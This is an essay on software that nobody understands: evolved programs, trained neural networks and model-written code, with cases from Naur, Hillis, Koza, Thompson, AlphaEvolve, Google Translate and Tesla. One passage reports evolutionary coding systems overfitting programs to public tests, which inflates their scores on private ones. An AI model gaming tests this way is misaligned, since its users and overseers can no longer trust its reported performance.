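# Code that nobody understands: its growth, its causes and whether opacity will dominate information technology

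## What it means that nobody understands a program

For most of the history of computing, a person wrote each program and could, with some effort, say what its parts were for. Three kinds of code can now be produced without a person writing them or understanding their parts. Engineers produce learned code by training a model on data. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model, called parameters or weights, which determine its behaviour. Evolved code comes from artificial evolution, in which a computer repeatedly varies a population of candidate programs and keeps the best scorers. More recently, AI models have begun to produce model-written code, which is ordinary source code (the text of a program in a language that people can read), and they write it faster than anyone reads it.

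People who say that nobody understands a program can mean quite different things. The claim that opacity will become a dominant feature of information technology therefore needs a definition of opacity, as well as figures and forecasts to support it. A system is opaque when no one can explain how it works well enough to predict, repair or change it with confidence.

### Understanding as something a person can do

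A person understands a program when she can explain why it acts as it does, predict what it will do on inputs that nobody has tried, and change it without breaking what already works. These abilities can be tested. For example, a manager who doubts that anyone understands the payroll system can ask the staff to explain an odd payslip from last month or to make a small change.

A person may have some of these abilities without the others. Rosenberg (1980), in *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, a master's thesis at MIT, pointed out that whether a system is incomprehensible depends on who is dealing with it and for what purpose. Reservation clerks may find an airline's booking system clear while the analysts who have to modify it find it very complex, and someone can know a system well enough to trust it in normal use but not well enough to risk changing it. Users of MACSYMA, a large program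 for problems in integral calculus, did not need to know its code, because they knew the mathematics and could use it to catch a wrong answer.

Nobody understands everything they use down to its foundations. Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early conversation program ELIZA, gives an example in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. An actuary uses mathematical tools whose underlying theory he almost certainly neither understands nor cares about, Weizenbaum writes in a passage that his grandchild Natalie reproduces on a blog. A program is therefore opaque in the strict sense only when no engineer can explain and repair it. A passenger's ignorance of the autopilot does no harm if an engineer somewhere can do both.

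### The program in its authors' heads

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main product of programming is a "theory" in the programmers' minds, and that the program's text is secondary. He rejected the common assumption that any competent newcomer can come to understand a program from its text and documentation. He took the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom a person has a theory if she can do a thing and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program can say which part of the world each part of the text corresponds to and why each part is as it is. She can also see how a new demand resembles what the program already does, which she needs to do to modify it well. Naur does not list the ability to predict what the program will do, though it is hard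 to see how anyone could modify a program well without it.

His main evidence was a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. One group had written it, and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger programming language. The second group received the full annotated source code, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice from the first group. In several major cases it still proposed additions that ignored facilities the documentation discussed at length and would have destroyed the design's simplicity. The first group spotted these cases at once and found simple solutions within the existing structure. Later, other programmers took over the extended compiler without the first group's guidance. After about ten years, a member of the first group learned that the original structure was still visible but that shapeless additions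 had made it useless.

Naur also described a system for monitoring industrial production, about 200,000 lines long. The programmers who installed it and traced its faults had worked on it since the design stage. They relied on their own knowledge and the annotated code, and could not think of any further documentation that would help them. Other groups ran particular installations and had both documentation and guidance, but they regularly got stuck on problems that the first group solved easily.

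Naur therefore described programs as living or dead. A program lives as long as a team that has its theory controls it, and dies when that team dissolves. A dead program may still run and produce useful results for years. Its death becomes apparent only when somebody asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. Naur called rebuilding the theory from documents alone strictly impossible, and he advised new teams to discard the old code and solve the problem afresh.

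Two cases, both from Naur's own experience or from people he knew, support the claim that documentation often fails to convey a design, but they cannot show that it must fail. To argue that it must, Naur drew on Ryle and the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. He held that having a theory means recognising that a new situation resembles a familiar one, and that nobody can reduce such recognition to rules, any more than one can write down criteria for recognising a face or a tune. The programmer and author Al Sweigart doubts this step in *Summary of "Programming as Theory Building"* (2025), and also asks whether language models could build a theory of a program from its code. Trained models now recognise faces, but they use parameters rather than criteria that anyone wrote down. Naur's point about rules survives this fairly well, but his further assumption that only human beings can hold such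 knowledge looks less secure.

### A worry older than machine learning

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, noticed before Naur that programs outgrow their programmers' understanding. His *Why Programming Is a Good Medium for Expressing Poorly Understood and Sloppily-Formulated Ideas* (1967) describes programs that grow by patches which their programmers only partly understand. The programmer loses track of the details and "begins to hope instead of know". Minsky expected the problem to become acute with time-sharing, which let several people work on one computer from separate terminals. They could each add to the same program independently, and it might improve although none of them understood the whole. He concluded that the familiar reassurance that a computer does only what its programmer told it to do doesn't hold for such programs, because they have no single programmer.

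Minsky was largely cheerful about such programs, but Weizenbaum was alarmed. *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (Weizenbaum, 1972) contrasts Mathlab, a program for applied mathematics, with many of the programs on which governments and armies relied. Mathlab rested on explicit theory, so, programming errors aside, a user who disputed a result was disputing a piece of mathematics. The other programs had no such basis. Teams had built them over years out of whatever techniques worked, and most of the original programmers had left by the time the programs came into use. As a result, Weizenbaum argued, institutions make decisions by rules that no one knows explicitly, and those rules become immune to change because any substantial alteration is likely to disable the whole system.

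Weizenbaum gave target selection in Vietnam and the Pentagon's war games as examples, but offered no documentation for either. He described the same process that Naur later reported in detail for the compiler. The authors leave, patches pile up, and by then people depend on the program too much to give it up. Weizenbaum also quoted the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who conceded in 1960 that people may sooner or later understand any machine they build. But Wiener added that this understanding may come long after the machine has finished its task, when criticism is useless.

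### Secrecy, lack of skill and the nature of the method

In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three forms of opacity in algorithms. The first is secrecy, where a company or government withholds the code. The second is a lack of technical skill, where a person can see the code but can't understand it. The third comes from the method itself. Kathleen Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, quotes Burrell's description of it as a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in a very large number of dimensions and reasoning on a human scale. Disclosing the code removes the first form and expert help makes up for the second, but neither removes the third.

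Creel, a philosopher of science, sets secrecy and inexperience aside and looks at what defeats skilled people with full access. She distinguishes three levels at which a system can be transparent:

- *Functional transparency* is knowing which algorithm, or step-by-step procedure, the program carries out. Climate models tend to lose it. Scientists build them by joining many smaller models, and make the joints hold with kludges, local fixes that work but have no theoretical reason behind them.
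- *Structural transparency* is knowing how the code brings that algorithm about. Cosmologists had used two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB, without knowing of certain errors in how they computed integrals. The errors surfaced only when a team ran the same model in both and compared the results.
- *Run transparency* is knowing what happened on one occasion, with particular data on a particular machine. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a telescope that hangs from a balloon, and no amount of reading the code would reveal it.

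Creel argues that a person can have any one of these without the others. A lecture slide from the University of St Andrews, *What computers shouldn't do*, illustrates this in its summary of Weizenbaum's views with the chess computer Deep Blue. A person may know how Deep Blue works and still not know why it made a particular move against Garry Kasparov. Which level matters depends on the job. An engineer who must change a program needs to understand its structure, while an investigator who wants to know why it failed on a particular occasion needs to understand that run.

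### Unreadable, unread and abandoned code

Burrell's classification has no obvious place for two common situations in which the code is available and the people are skilled, yet nobody understands it. People often lump these situations together with the opacity of trained models, although the remedies differ.

There is some code that nobody can read in a useful sense. A patient person who had a neural network's parameters could follow a new image through every layer and work out how the network will classify it. Creel grants this, at least for smaller networks, but observes that it would not show why the network classifies images correctly or how much each unit contributed. The philosopher Paul Humphreys had suggested that a computation becomes transparent if one imagines it slowed down until a person could examine every step. Creel replies that examining a long program this way could take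 longer than a human life, and that a person could know each step without knowing how the steps work together.

Other code could be read but has not been. For example, a team may accept source code written by a model because it passes the tests, and so build up what engineers call comprehension debt. Understanding this code would only take time, and a manager can estimate how much. The boundary with unreadable code is not sharp, because even plain code can be too long for any team to read.

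Legacy code is old source code that is still in use, although the authors who understood it and their reasons for writing it as they did are largely gone. It corresponds to Naur's dead program. A newcomer can read each line and still not know why it is there, and the reasons may not be recorded anywhere. Model-written code that nobody read at the time fits Naur's scheme badly because no team ever had a theory of it, so there is no earlier understanding to recover and no former author to ask.

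### One rule in three forms

The rule for leap years is short enough to show the difference. Writing "y mod 4" for the remainder when one divides the year y by 4, a programmer would put it like this:

```
leap if  y mod 4 = 0  and  (y mod 100 ≠ 0  or  y mod 400 = 0)
```

A maintainer of a leap-year program can explain every clause by the calendar rule it implements. She can predict that the program will not count 2100 as a leap year. If a government removed 4000 from the list of leap years, she would add one clause and would know where to put it.

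Suppose instead that an evolutionary search, which scored candidates only on right answers, had returned this:

```
leap if  (9y + 48) mod (16 − 12 × min(1, 7y mod 25)) = 0
```

The formula is correct for every year, although neither 100 nor 400 appears in it. It works because 100 is 4 × 25 and 400 is 16 × 25, so it can test years divisible by 25 for divisibility by 16, and all other years for divisibility by 4. The 7, the 9 and the 48 do nothing useful. A maintainer who knows some arithmetic could work this out in an afternoon, and would then understand the formula completely. Until then, she can compute the answer for any year but can't explain why it is correct, and editing the formula is risky. Deleting the 48 has no effect, but changing it to 50 makes 2026 a leap year and 2024 an ordinary one. To stop 4000 from being a leap year, she would probably leave the formula alone and put a special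 case in front of it, which would work but would be a kludge.

Now suppose the rule is in a small neural network that takes the four digits of the year and returns yes or no. With ten inputs for each digit and a single layer of sixteen units between input and output, the network has 673 parameters, which are numbers such as −0.83 and 2.17. None of them stands for centuries. Suppose its training examples ran from 1901 to 2099, a period in which every fourth year is a leap year because 2000 is divisible by 400. A network that got all 199 examples right might therefore answer either way for 2100, and the maintainer would have to run it to find out, because she could not tell from the parameters. To exclude 4000 from the leap years, she could retrain the network with new examples and then check that no other answer had changed, or she could put the same special case in front of it.

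In this toy case she can still check the network by running it on all 10,000 four-digit years and comparing its answers with the written rule. This works only because there are few possible inputs and somebody already has the rule. Neither condition holds for a model that looks for tumours in scans.

Over time, people can stop understanding even the written version. Suppose a programmer added a clause that made 1900 a leap year, to match the files of an older system, and then retired. Anyone could read the clause, but without knowing its purpose, a conscientious newcomer would take it for a mistake, delete it, and corrupt the old dates.

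### What "dominant" could mean

The share of new code that no person understands is the most direct measure of whether opacity dominates, and in principle the easiest to calculate. But it gives equal weight to a throwaway script and the control software of a power station, and it works poorly for learned code, because parameters do not come in lines.

Another measure is the share of consequential operations, such as loan decisions, diagnoses, payments and vehicle steering, that pass through an opaque component. This share can be high even when little of the code is opaque, because one trained model may contribute to millions of decisions a day. It can also be low while most new code is opaque, if that code runs games and internal dashboards.

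Being able to get an explanation when they need one matters most to the people affected. The person asking may be an engineer during an outage, an applicant whom a bank has refused, or a court. Wiener's point about time applies here, because a true explanation is of little use if it arrives after the outage or after the appeal has closed. A payments company could let AI write most of its code and still meet this standard if it kept people who understood the part that moves the money.

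## Programs produced by artificial evolution

An engineer can use an evolutionary algorithm without knowing how to solve the problem, as long as she can score attempts at it. The computer then searches for a solution by trial and selection.

The leap-year rule illustrates the steps. The computer starts with a population of, say, a thousand random formulas. It runs each one on many years and scores it by the number of right answers, a measure called a fitness function. A formula that classifies every year as ordinary scores 75.75%, because 303 of every 400 years are ordinary, and one that accepts every year divisible by 4 as a leap year scores 99.25%. Selection removes the low scorers, and the computer refills the population with altered copies of the survivors. Mutation changes a number or an operation at random, and recombination joins part of one formula to part of another. The computer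 repeats this cycle, often for thousands of generations.

This loop doesn't reward clarity, because the score depends only on the answers. The useless 48 in the evolved leap-year formula doesn't lower its score, so selection doesn't favor removing it. A programmer would delete the 48, if only to avoid confusing colleagues. An engineer can add a penalty for length, but short programs can be obscure too.

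### Sorting networks and their parasites

W. Daniel Hillis used the Connection Machine, an early parallel computer he invented, to evolve sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed list of comparisons, each of which swaps the numbers in two given positions if they are in the wrong order. Three numbers can be sorted by comparing the first with the second, the second with the third, and then the first with the second again. For sixteen numbers, a short list is much harder to find. In 1962 Bose and Nelson published a method that needed 65 comparisons and conjectured that this was the minimum. Others reduced the number to 63 and then 62, and in 1969 Green found a network with 60.

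*Co-evolving parasites improve simulated evolution as an optimization procedure* (Hillis, 1990) describes a population of 65,536 candidate sorting networks. The computer scored each network by the share of sample inputs it sorted correctly, let the better half reproduce, and repeated this for up to 5,000 generations. The best network had 65 comparisons, no better than the 1962 result. Hillis found that this happened because the population settled on fairly good networks that almost any change made worse, and because nearly every candidate soon passed most of the tests.

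He therefore let the tests evolve as well. A second population, which he called parasites, consisted of sets of 10 to 20 inputs, and each set scored a point for every input that the network at the same place failed to sort. When many networks shared a weakness, the tests that exposed it multiplied. The best network from these runs had 61 comparisons, one more than Green's. Most of the best known networks begin with the same 32 comparisons, and Hillis helped the search by putting these into the starting population.

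Anyone can check such a network completely with 65,536 tests, because a network that sorts every sequence of sixteen zeros and ones will sort any sixteen numbers. The tests don't show why it works. In Web of Stories' *Recreating evolution inside a computer*, an interview from October 2016, Hillis recalled that he could see all the lines of the sorting programs he had evolved, "but I couldn't explain how they worked". A list of 61 comparisons fits on a page, so length was not the obstacle. He knew what each step did but could not say why the steps together sorted the numbers. Creel pointed out this gap in her reply to Humphreys.

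### A formula from Koza's system

John Koza, a computer scientist at Stanford, evolved whole formulas by swapping branches between them, a method known as genetic programming. In one test he took about 200 points on two intertwined spirals and looked for a formula that would work out, from a point's coordinates x and y, which spiral it lay on. His system started with 10,000 random formulas and eventually produced one that classified every point correctly. Kevin Kelly prints it in *Out of Control*, his 1994 book on machines and evolution. The following branch makes up roughly half of it, here in ordinary notation, with rounded constants and k for −0.285:

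```
sin( if  (if y ≤ x + y then x − y else 2y)  ≤  x²
     then sin( if  y/y ≤ sin(sin(y/0.304)) / x
               then y/0.304
               else sin(sin( if  (if sin((sin x)/k) ≤ −x/0.104
                                  then x − y else x + y)  ≤  sin((sin x)/k)
                             then sin(sin((sin x)/k))
                             else x + 3y )) )
     else y/0.304 )
```

The y/y is a roundabout way to write 1. In five places, the full formula adds −0.125 and −0.16 to get −0.285. The test at the top of the branch nearly matches the one that opens the whole formula, probably because a swap put a copy there. Koza eventually worked out how the formula works by tracing it back through its ancestors. Kelly remarks that almost any high-school algebra student could write an elegant one-line answer. That is true if the student can use a point's distance and angle from the centre,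 but the evolved formula contains no operation that gives either, so some of its ugliness may come from the operations Koza supplied.

Koza also tried rewarding brevity. Rewarding it from the start of a run produced simple formulas that performed poorly. He had some evidence that finding a working formula first and trimming it afterwards worked better. He thought brevity overrated in any case and called it a "human esthetic".

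### A circuit that depended on its chip

Hillis and Koza evolved instructions, which should work the same way on any computer. Adrian Thompson, of the University of Sussex, evolved a physical circuit, which he presented at a conference in 1996. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes his use of a field-programmable gate array, a chip with a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections a computer can reset. He used a corner of 10 by 10 cells, which took 1,800 bits to configure.

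The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by producing a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Thompson gave it no clock. A signal passes through a cell in less than five billionths of a second, while one cycle of the lower tone lasts a thousandth of a second, about 200,000 times as long. Many people thought the task impossible.

Thompson started with 50 random bit strings. The computer loaded each string onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone, and scored the string by the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. The best string went into the next generation unchanged. Recombination and mutation produced the other 49, with an average of 2.7 mutations in each. The best of the original strings put out 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 3,500 the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope except for rare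 spikes, which disappeared by about generation 4,100. The 5,000 generations took two to three weeks, mostly for testing.

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held their outputs constant, and released a cell again if performance fell. The circuit needed only 32 cells. Some of these had no connections, direct or indirect, through which they could affect the output. One of them did not send its result to any other cell, yet the circuit worked badly when he held that result constant. He suggested that such cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

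Thompson also explained why human designs don't look like this. Nobody can work with equations for every piece of metal and silicon at once, so designers divide a system into parts they can understand, restrict how the parts interact, and build upwards. The evolutionary search did not need these restrictions, which make design possible for people and also make the result readable.

Without them, the circuit depended on the conditions in which it had evolved. It worked over the range of about 10 °C that the chip had experienced during the run, but began to make errors when Thompson warmed the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. When he moved the best design to another corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, although another 100 generations restored perfect performance there.

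*Analysis of Unconventional Evolved Electronics*, a later study of the circuit, found that the unconnected cells lie beside the paths of important signals and slightly alter their delays. The study did not explain the timing mechanism. The circuit goes still within about 20 billionths of a second of the start of each pulse, yet its output when the pulse ends depends on how long the pulse lasted. Neither a simulation nor a copy made from separate chips reproduced this. The analysts guessed that a stray capacitance on the chip slowly gained or lost charge. Even without an explanation, they could predict that the circuit is very unlikely to become erratic after long use, because every pulse returns it to the same state.

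Thompson's circuit is an extreme case, and evolved hardware varies a good deal. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) reports that Bird and Layzell, who evolved oscillators, often could not work out afterwards how the circuits functioned. It also cites a researcher named Lohn, who observed that several evolutionary programs had produced designs that were already patented. An engineer who knew those patents could presumably have understood the evolved versions too.

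### Why evolved code stayed marginal

By 2018 a bibliography of genetic programming had more than 10,000 entries, and some researchers had predicted that evolved software would one day prevail. Yet it seems nobody had evolved, from scratch and without human help, a program that would take an average programmer even an hour to write.

Part of the difficulty with artificial evolution is scoring the candidates. Toffoli (2000), in *What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms*, asks the reader to imagine evolving a camera from assorted materials. A scoring rule that rewards only a finished, working camera gives the search no guidance until one has evolved. The rule must therefore reward useful intermediate steps in a sensible order, such as a lens, a shutter and a light-tight box. But an engineer who can write such a rule already knows much of the design that evolution was supposed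 to produce.

Thompson's experience supports this. His early scoring rules checked only whether the output was above or below a threshold, and those experiments failed. He also had to calibrate the final rule carefully, or circuits that merely connected the input to the output would have scored above zero and trapped the search.

Toffoli adds that comparisons with nature mislead engineers, because natural evolution never had to meet a specification. The cheetah is fast, but stealth might have served its ancestors just as well. In nature, the criteria for success also change, as when trees that grow taller force their neighbours to grow taller still. Hillis's parasites reproduced this kind of competition within an engineering task. This was possible because sorting is so easy to check, and few software requirements are as easy to check.

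Programs are also hard to improve through small random changes. A slightly altered antenna or fan blade usually performs slightly better or worse, but a slightly altered program often doesn't run at all, so its score is little help in deciding where to search next. Each extra bit in a candidate's description doubles the number of possible candidates. In 2017 a system called AI Programmer needed 5,700 generations to produce a program that printed "hi", and more than six million for one that printed "I love all humans". The evolved programs in the literature as of 2009 contained at most two nested loops. Engineers mostly used artificial evolution to tune parts of designs whose overall form they had already chosen.

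Artificial evolution is slow because it has to run every candidate. Thompson's experiment needed about 250,000 tests of five seconds each for a circuit with one input and one output. A large program has thousands of behaviours to check and far more ways to go wrong. Faster computers help, but they did not make random mutation practical. Engineers returned to the method when they found a better source of changes, which had itself taken an enormous amount of computing to produce.

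### Language models in place of random mutation

Language models are trained on large amounts of human-written code, so the changes they propose tend to be ones a programmer might try, and the resulting programs run far more often than randomly changed ones. Google DeepMind used a language model in this way in its FunSearch system, announced in December 2023. The system's best-known result concerned cap sets, which are sets of points in a grid with three positions along each dimension, chosen so that no three points lie on a line. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a program that constructs a cap set of 512 points; the largest known before had 496.

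FunSearch evolved a single short function inside a program that a person had written. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, can change much larger pieces of code. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes its loop, which resembles Hillis's. A language model alters some of the better programs in the population, and an evaluator, usually written by the user, scores the results. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to encryption code for Google's own chips, explains that the search maintains variety by keeping good programs that differ in features such as length and complexity. Because the search uses length to tell programs apart, a long program need not lose to a short one.

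AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than repeated use of Volker Strassen's 1969 method requires. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of AI systems for research, also lists AlphaEvolve's work on data-centre scheduling, circuit design and compiler-generated code. Google put a scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve into production and said that it recovered, on average, 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. Few evolved programs had been in daily use before.

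Open versions soon followed, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its system matches or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmark problems. By May 2026 researchers had used such systems on compilers, cosmology and code for graphics processors.

These systems do not remove Toffoli's difficulty. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve on mathematical problems spent many months discovering hidden constraints and working out which rewards would lead to valid solutions. Language models have made it much easier to find changes worth testing, but someone still has to know what counts as success. The method therefore suits problems whose solutions can be scored easily and reliably, for example by running time or the size of a mathematical object.

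### Whether the new output is readable

Google DeepMind listed human-readable code as an advantage of its scheduling rule, and the rule is indeed readable. The published version is a few lines of arithmetic on the processor capacity and memory that a job needs and that each machine has free. It favours machines where the job would take up similar fractions of both, which helps to avoid leaving a machine with plenty of one and none of the other. An engineer can explain and change the rule, and predict which of two machines it will choose. FunSearch is a stronger example because mathematicians learned something from its code. They noticed an unexpected symmetry when they read one of its programs, then limited a further search to symmetric solutions and improved a more general bound on the size of cap sets.

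The developers chose both examples, and both programs are short. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) examined a broader sample of 121 runs of four openly available systems on 16 problems in mathematics and competitive programming. The most frequent edit by far was adjusting numerical constants. In the mathematical runs, the best program was typically a third longer than the starting program and contained 70% more numbers. The competition programs started large and hardly grew. About 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines that earlier edits had deleted.

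These figures measure size and editing, so they bear only indirectly on whether an engineer could explain the programs, but they do suggest where she would get stuck. A language model usually gives a constant a name that indicates its purpose, but the name doesn't explain why one value scores better than its neighbours. Readable code can also owe its score to peculiarities of the test, so a person could understand every line and still predict the program's performance wrongly. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored some of the competition programs on private tests and found that two of the four systems had overfitted their programs to the public tests on at least 30% of the problems. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve improved its public score while losing 1,610 rating points on the private tests.

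The new programs are easier to read than Koza's formula mainly because a language model writes the changes, and it tends to follow the style of the human code it learned from. The scoring rule still does not reward clarity, just as in 1990. The runs were also short. Each had only 100 steps, and the winning program was typically four to six edits away from the starting one, whereas Thompson's search ran for 5,000 generations. Over thousands of edits, tuned constants and leftover fragments could accumulate as they did in Koza's formula. An engineer who wants to maintain the result would benefit from following Koza's approach to length, which means letting the search find something that works, then simplifying it and writing down why it works while the record of the search still exists.

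## Trained models that replace written rules

An evolutionary search has to run each altered program to find out whether the alteration helped. Training a neural network is far more efficient, because a computer can calculate which way to change all the parameters at once to reduce the error. This is why engineers can produce models with billions of parameters, while evolved programs stayed small. In fields such as translation, driving and weather forecasting, these models now do work that conventional programs used to do alone.

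### How training works

A neural network consists of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by parameters, adds the results and one further parameter, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. Engineers choose how many units to use and how to connect them, and usually start with random parameters.

The network then takes in an example, such as an English sentence, and computes a prediction, such as a French one. A formula compares the prediction with the right answer and gives the error as a number. A procedure called backpropagation works backwards from the error to calculate how much a slight change in each parameter would raise or lower it. The computer moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the error, then goes on to the next examples. Google's translation models of 2016 went through about 2.5 million such steps in a week, using some 300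 million pairs of sentences, according to *Moving to Neural Machine Translation at Google* (Schuster, 2017).

A very small network can still be read as a rule. Take a hall light with a switch at each end, which is on when exactly one switch is up. Logicians call this relation exclusive-or. Let a and b be 1 for a switch that is up and 0 for one that is down. Two units between input and output are enough:

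```
h1 = max(0, a + b)
h2 = max(0, a + b − 1)
light = h1 − 2 × h2
```

The network has nine parameters, counting the ones and zeros that the formulas leave out. The first unit counts the switches that are up. The second gives 1 only if both are up, in which case the output subtracts 2 from the count. The light is therefore on when exactly one switch is up. An electrician can explain this network, predict what it will do and change it. For example, if she wanted the light to be on when both switches are up as well, she would change the −2 to −1.

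Training would use a different method from hers. Suppose it had produced these parameters, but with −1.5 in place of −2. With both switches up, the output is 0.5 instead of 0. A programmer would correct the one wrong number, but a training step on this example changes all nine, since each affects the error. A typical small step lowers the output from 0.5 to 0.19, but it also lowers the output for a single raised switch from 1, the correct value, to 0.81. Training on later examples raises that second output again, and after many rounds all the errors become small.

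The resulting parameters are rarely tidy. Doubling every number going into a unit and halving the number coming out leaves the network's answers unchanged, so countless sets of nine numbers compute the same rule. Training may also find a different rule with the same effect, in which one unit detects "a without b" and the other "b without a".

### Why larger networks can't be read this way

In the light-switch network each unit has one job. Large networks mostly lack this convenience, and a small example shows why. Suppose a network must record whether a photograph contains fur, wheels or writing, and has only two units for the purpose, which in this case can pass on negative numbers. It could use these patterns:

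| Feature | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| Fur | 1 | 0 |
| Wheels | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Writing | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To check for wheels, a later unit multiplies the two values by −0.5 and 0.87 and adds the products. The result is about 1 if the photograph contains only wheels, and about −0.5 if it contains only fur or only writing. The cut-off at zero changes the negative result to 0. If two features are present, each comes out at half strength, and if all three are present, they cancel out. The scheme therefore fits three features into two units and works well as long as the features seldom occur together.

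The drawback is that neither unit means anything by itself. The first responds to all three features, and wheels are spread over both units. Researchers call this superposition, and each layer of a large model can hold far more features than it has units. Engineers also get only the parameters, without a table like the one above or a list of the features. Research on recovering such lists is still under way.

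Reading a billion parameters at one a second, without stopping, would take a person about 32 years, and the largest models have hundreds of times as many. Even after reading them all, the person would not know what any of them was for.

### Karpathy's thesis

Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, argued in *Software 2.0* (Karpathy, 2017) that neural networks were the start of a new way to make software. In what he called Software 1.0, a programmer writes every instruction. In Software 2.0, an engineer states a goal, often as examples with correct answers, and chooses a rough layout for the network. Training then finds parameters that meet the goal. On this view, the examples are the source code, and training compiles them into a program. If the program fails in rare cases, engineers add examples of those cases. Karpathy expected programming teams to split into people who curate data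 and a few who maintain the written code around the model.

Besides better results, Karpathy listed practical advantages. A network consists almost entirely of two simple operations, which makes it easier to build chips for. It takes the same time and memory for every input and is almost certain never to get stuck in an endless loop. Engineers can also join two separately trained networks and train them further together. Karpathy counted this as a benefit, but it makes the software harder to understand. Programmers divide software into modules so that they can understand one at a time, much as Thompson said of circuit designers, and joint training blurs the divisions. Karpathy did admit that when a large network works well, "it's very hard to tell how".

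Karpathy added a third category, Software 3.0, in his June 2025 talk *Software Is Changing (Again)*. In Software 3.0, people program a language model by writing instructions in English. To sort reviews into favourable and unfavourable, for example, a team can write rules, train a network or ask a language model. He advised newcomers to learn all three approaches because each has its strengths.

Later that year, Karpathy offered a test for what trained models would take over. He wrote in *Verifiability* (Karpathy, 2025) that the best way to predict what computers would automate in the 1980s was to ask whether somebody could specify the task exactly, as with bookkeeping. For trained models, he now asks whether a computer can check the result. In the passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes, Karpathy adds that the model must be able to start again and make many attempts, each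 with a score. The 2017 essay had already required that repeated evaluation be easy, so this is mostly a change of emphasis.

### Google Translate

Karpathy's essay pointed to Google as the company furthest along in rewriting its own software. Google's translation service is the most quoted case, usually with the figure from a headline in Jack Clark's newsletter (2017), *Google shrinks language translation code from 500,000 to 500 lines with AI*. Google's launch announcement and Schuster's slides describe a simplification but give no line count. The 500 lines could cover only the description of the model, not TensorFlow, the Google machine-learning toolkit it was built with, which is itself a very large body of written code.

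People also tend to misdescribe what the network replaced, which was code that was already partly learned. Translation by written grammar had failed long before. *The Great A.I. Awakening* (Lewis-Kraus, 2016) notes that languages have about as many exceptions as rules, and that a system built on rules may well turn "minister of agriculture" into "priest of farming". Google's service was statistical from its launch in 2006. Jeff Dean (2026), a senior Google engineer who worked on it, recalls that it used a model of five-word sequences trained on trillions of words. It translated words and short phrases largely independently, and Schuster describes it as many pieces that engineers had tuned more or less separately. High Scalability's *Jeff Dean on Large-Scale Deep Learning at Google* notes that such subsystems usually need a lot of complicated code to join them, which a single trained model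 makes unnecessary.

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) reports that people who compared translations of isolated simple sentences found 60% fewer errors on average with the new method. *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale* (Le and Schuster, 2016) gives a reduction of 55% to 85% for several major language pairs, on sentences from Wikipedia and news sites. On a quality scale from 0 to 6, Google considered an improvement of 0.1 worth launching, and translations into English from Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Turkish improved by 0.6 to 1.5. Google had expected the change to take three years but launched after 13.5 months. But in a message that Willison reproduces, Eric Lehman of Google wrote that the new method more or less wiped out past advantages, and that a small startup then beat Google's translator on benchmarks.

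Some readable, hand-written code remained, partly to correct known faults in the output of a network that nobody can read. The network gives a probability for each next piece of a word, and a search procedure keeps several candidate sentences and picks the best. A sentence's probability is the product of the probabilities of its pieces, so every extra piece lowers it, and an uncorrected search would favour short translations. The engineers therefore wrote a correction for length, and they added a rule that penalises candidates that leave part of the original untranslated.

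Google's engineers had partly understood the old system. They could hardly have reviewed statistics drawn from trillions of words, but they could trace a bad translation to a particular phrase and its recorded equivalents. They could not trace the new network's errors this way. Schuster lists a Korean translation in which "5 days ago" became six days ago, and a Chinese one in which "xxx" became "Oxford dictionary". Many translated news sentences began with "Reuters". News reports and dictionary pages in the training data presumably caused some of these errors, but there was no line to correct, so the engineers had to clean the data and train the network again. On average, the network still handled numbers better than the system it replaced.

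### Tesla's driving software

At Tesla, Karpathy saw neural networks replace code that people had written. In his 2025 talk, he recalls that the company's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, at first used networks only to recognise things in camera images and relied on a great deal of C++ code for the rest. As the networks grew, the team deleted more and more of that code. For example, a network replaced the code that combined information from the different cameras and over time.

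The figure of 300,000 lines comes from a later step, after Karpathy had left. Tesla stated in the release notes for version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, which reached customers in early 2024, that a single network trained on millions of video clips had replaced over 300,000 lines of C++ for driving on city streets. Nobody outside Tesla has counted the lines. At first, the cars still used the older code on motorways. Tesla hasn't published what written code remains around the network, though some must still plan the route and pass commands to the brakes and steering.

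Tesla's gain is harder to determine. Many drivers found the new version smoother, but the company does not appear to have published a comparison of the two versions on the same roads. The case shows that a trained model can replace written rules, but it provides little evidence of how much better the model drives.

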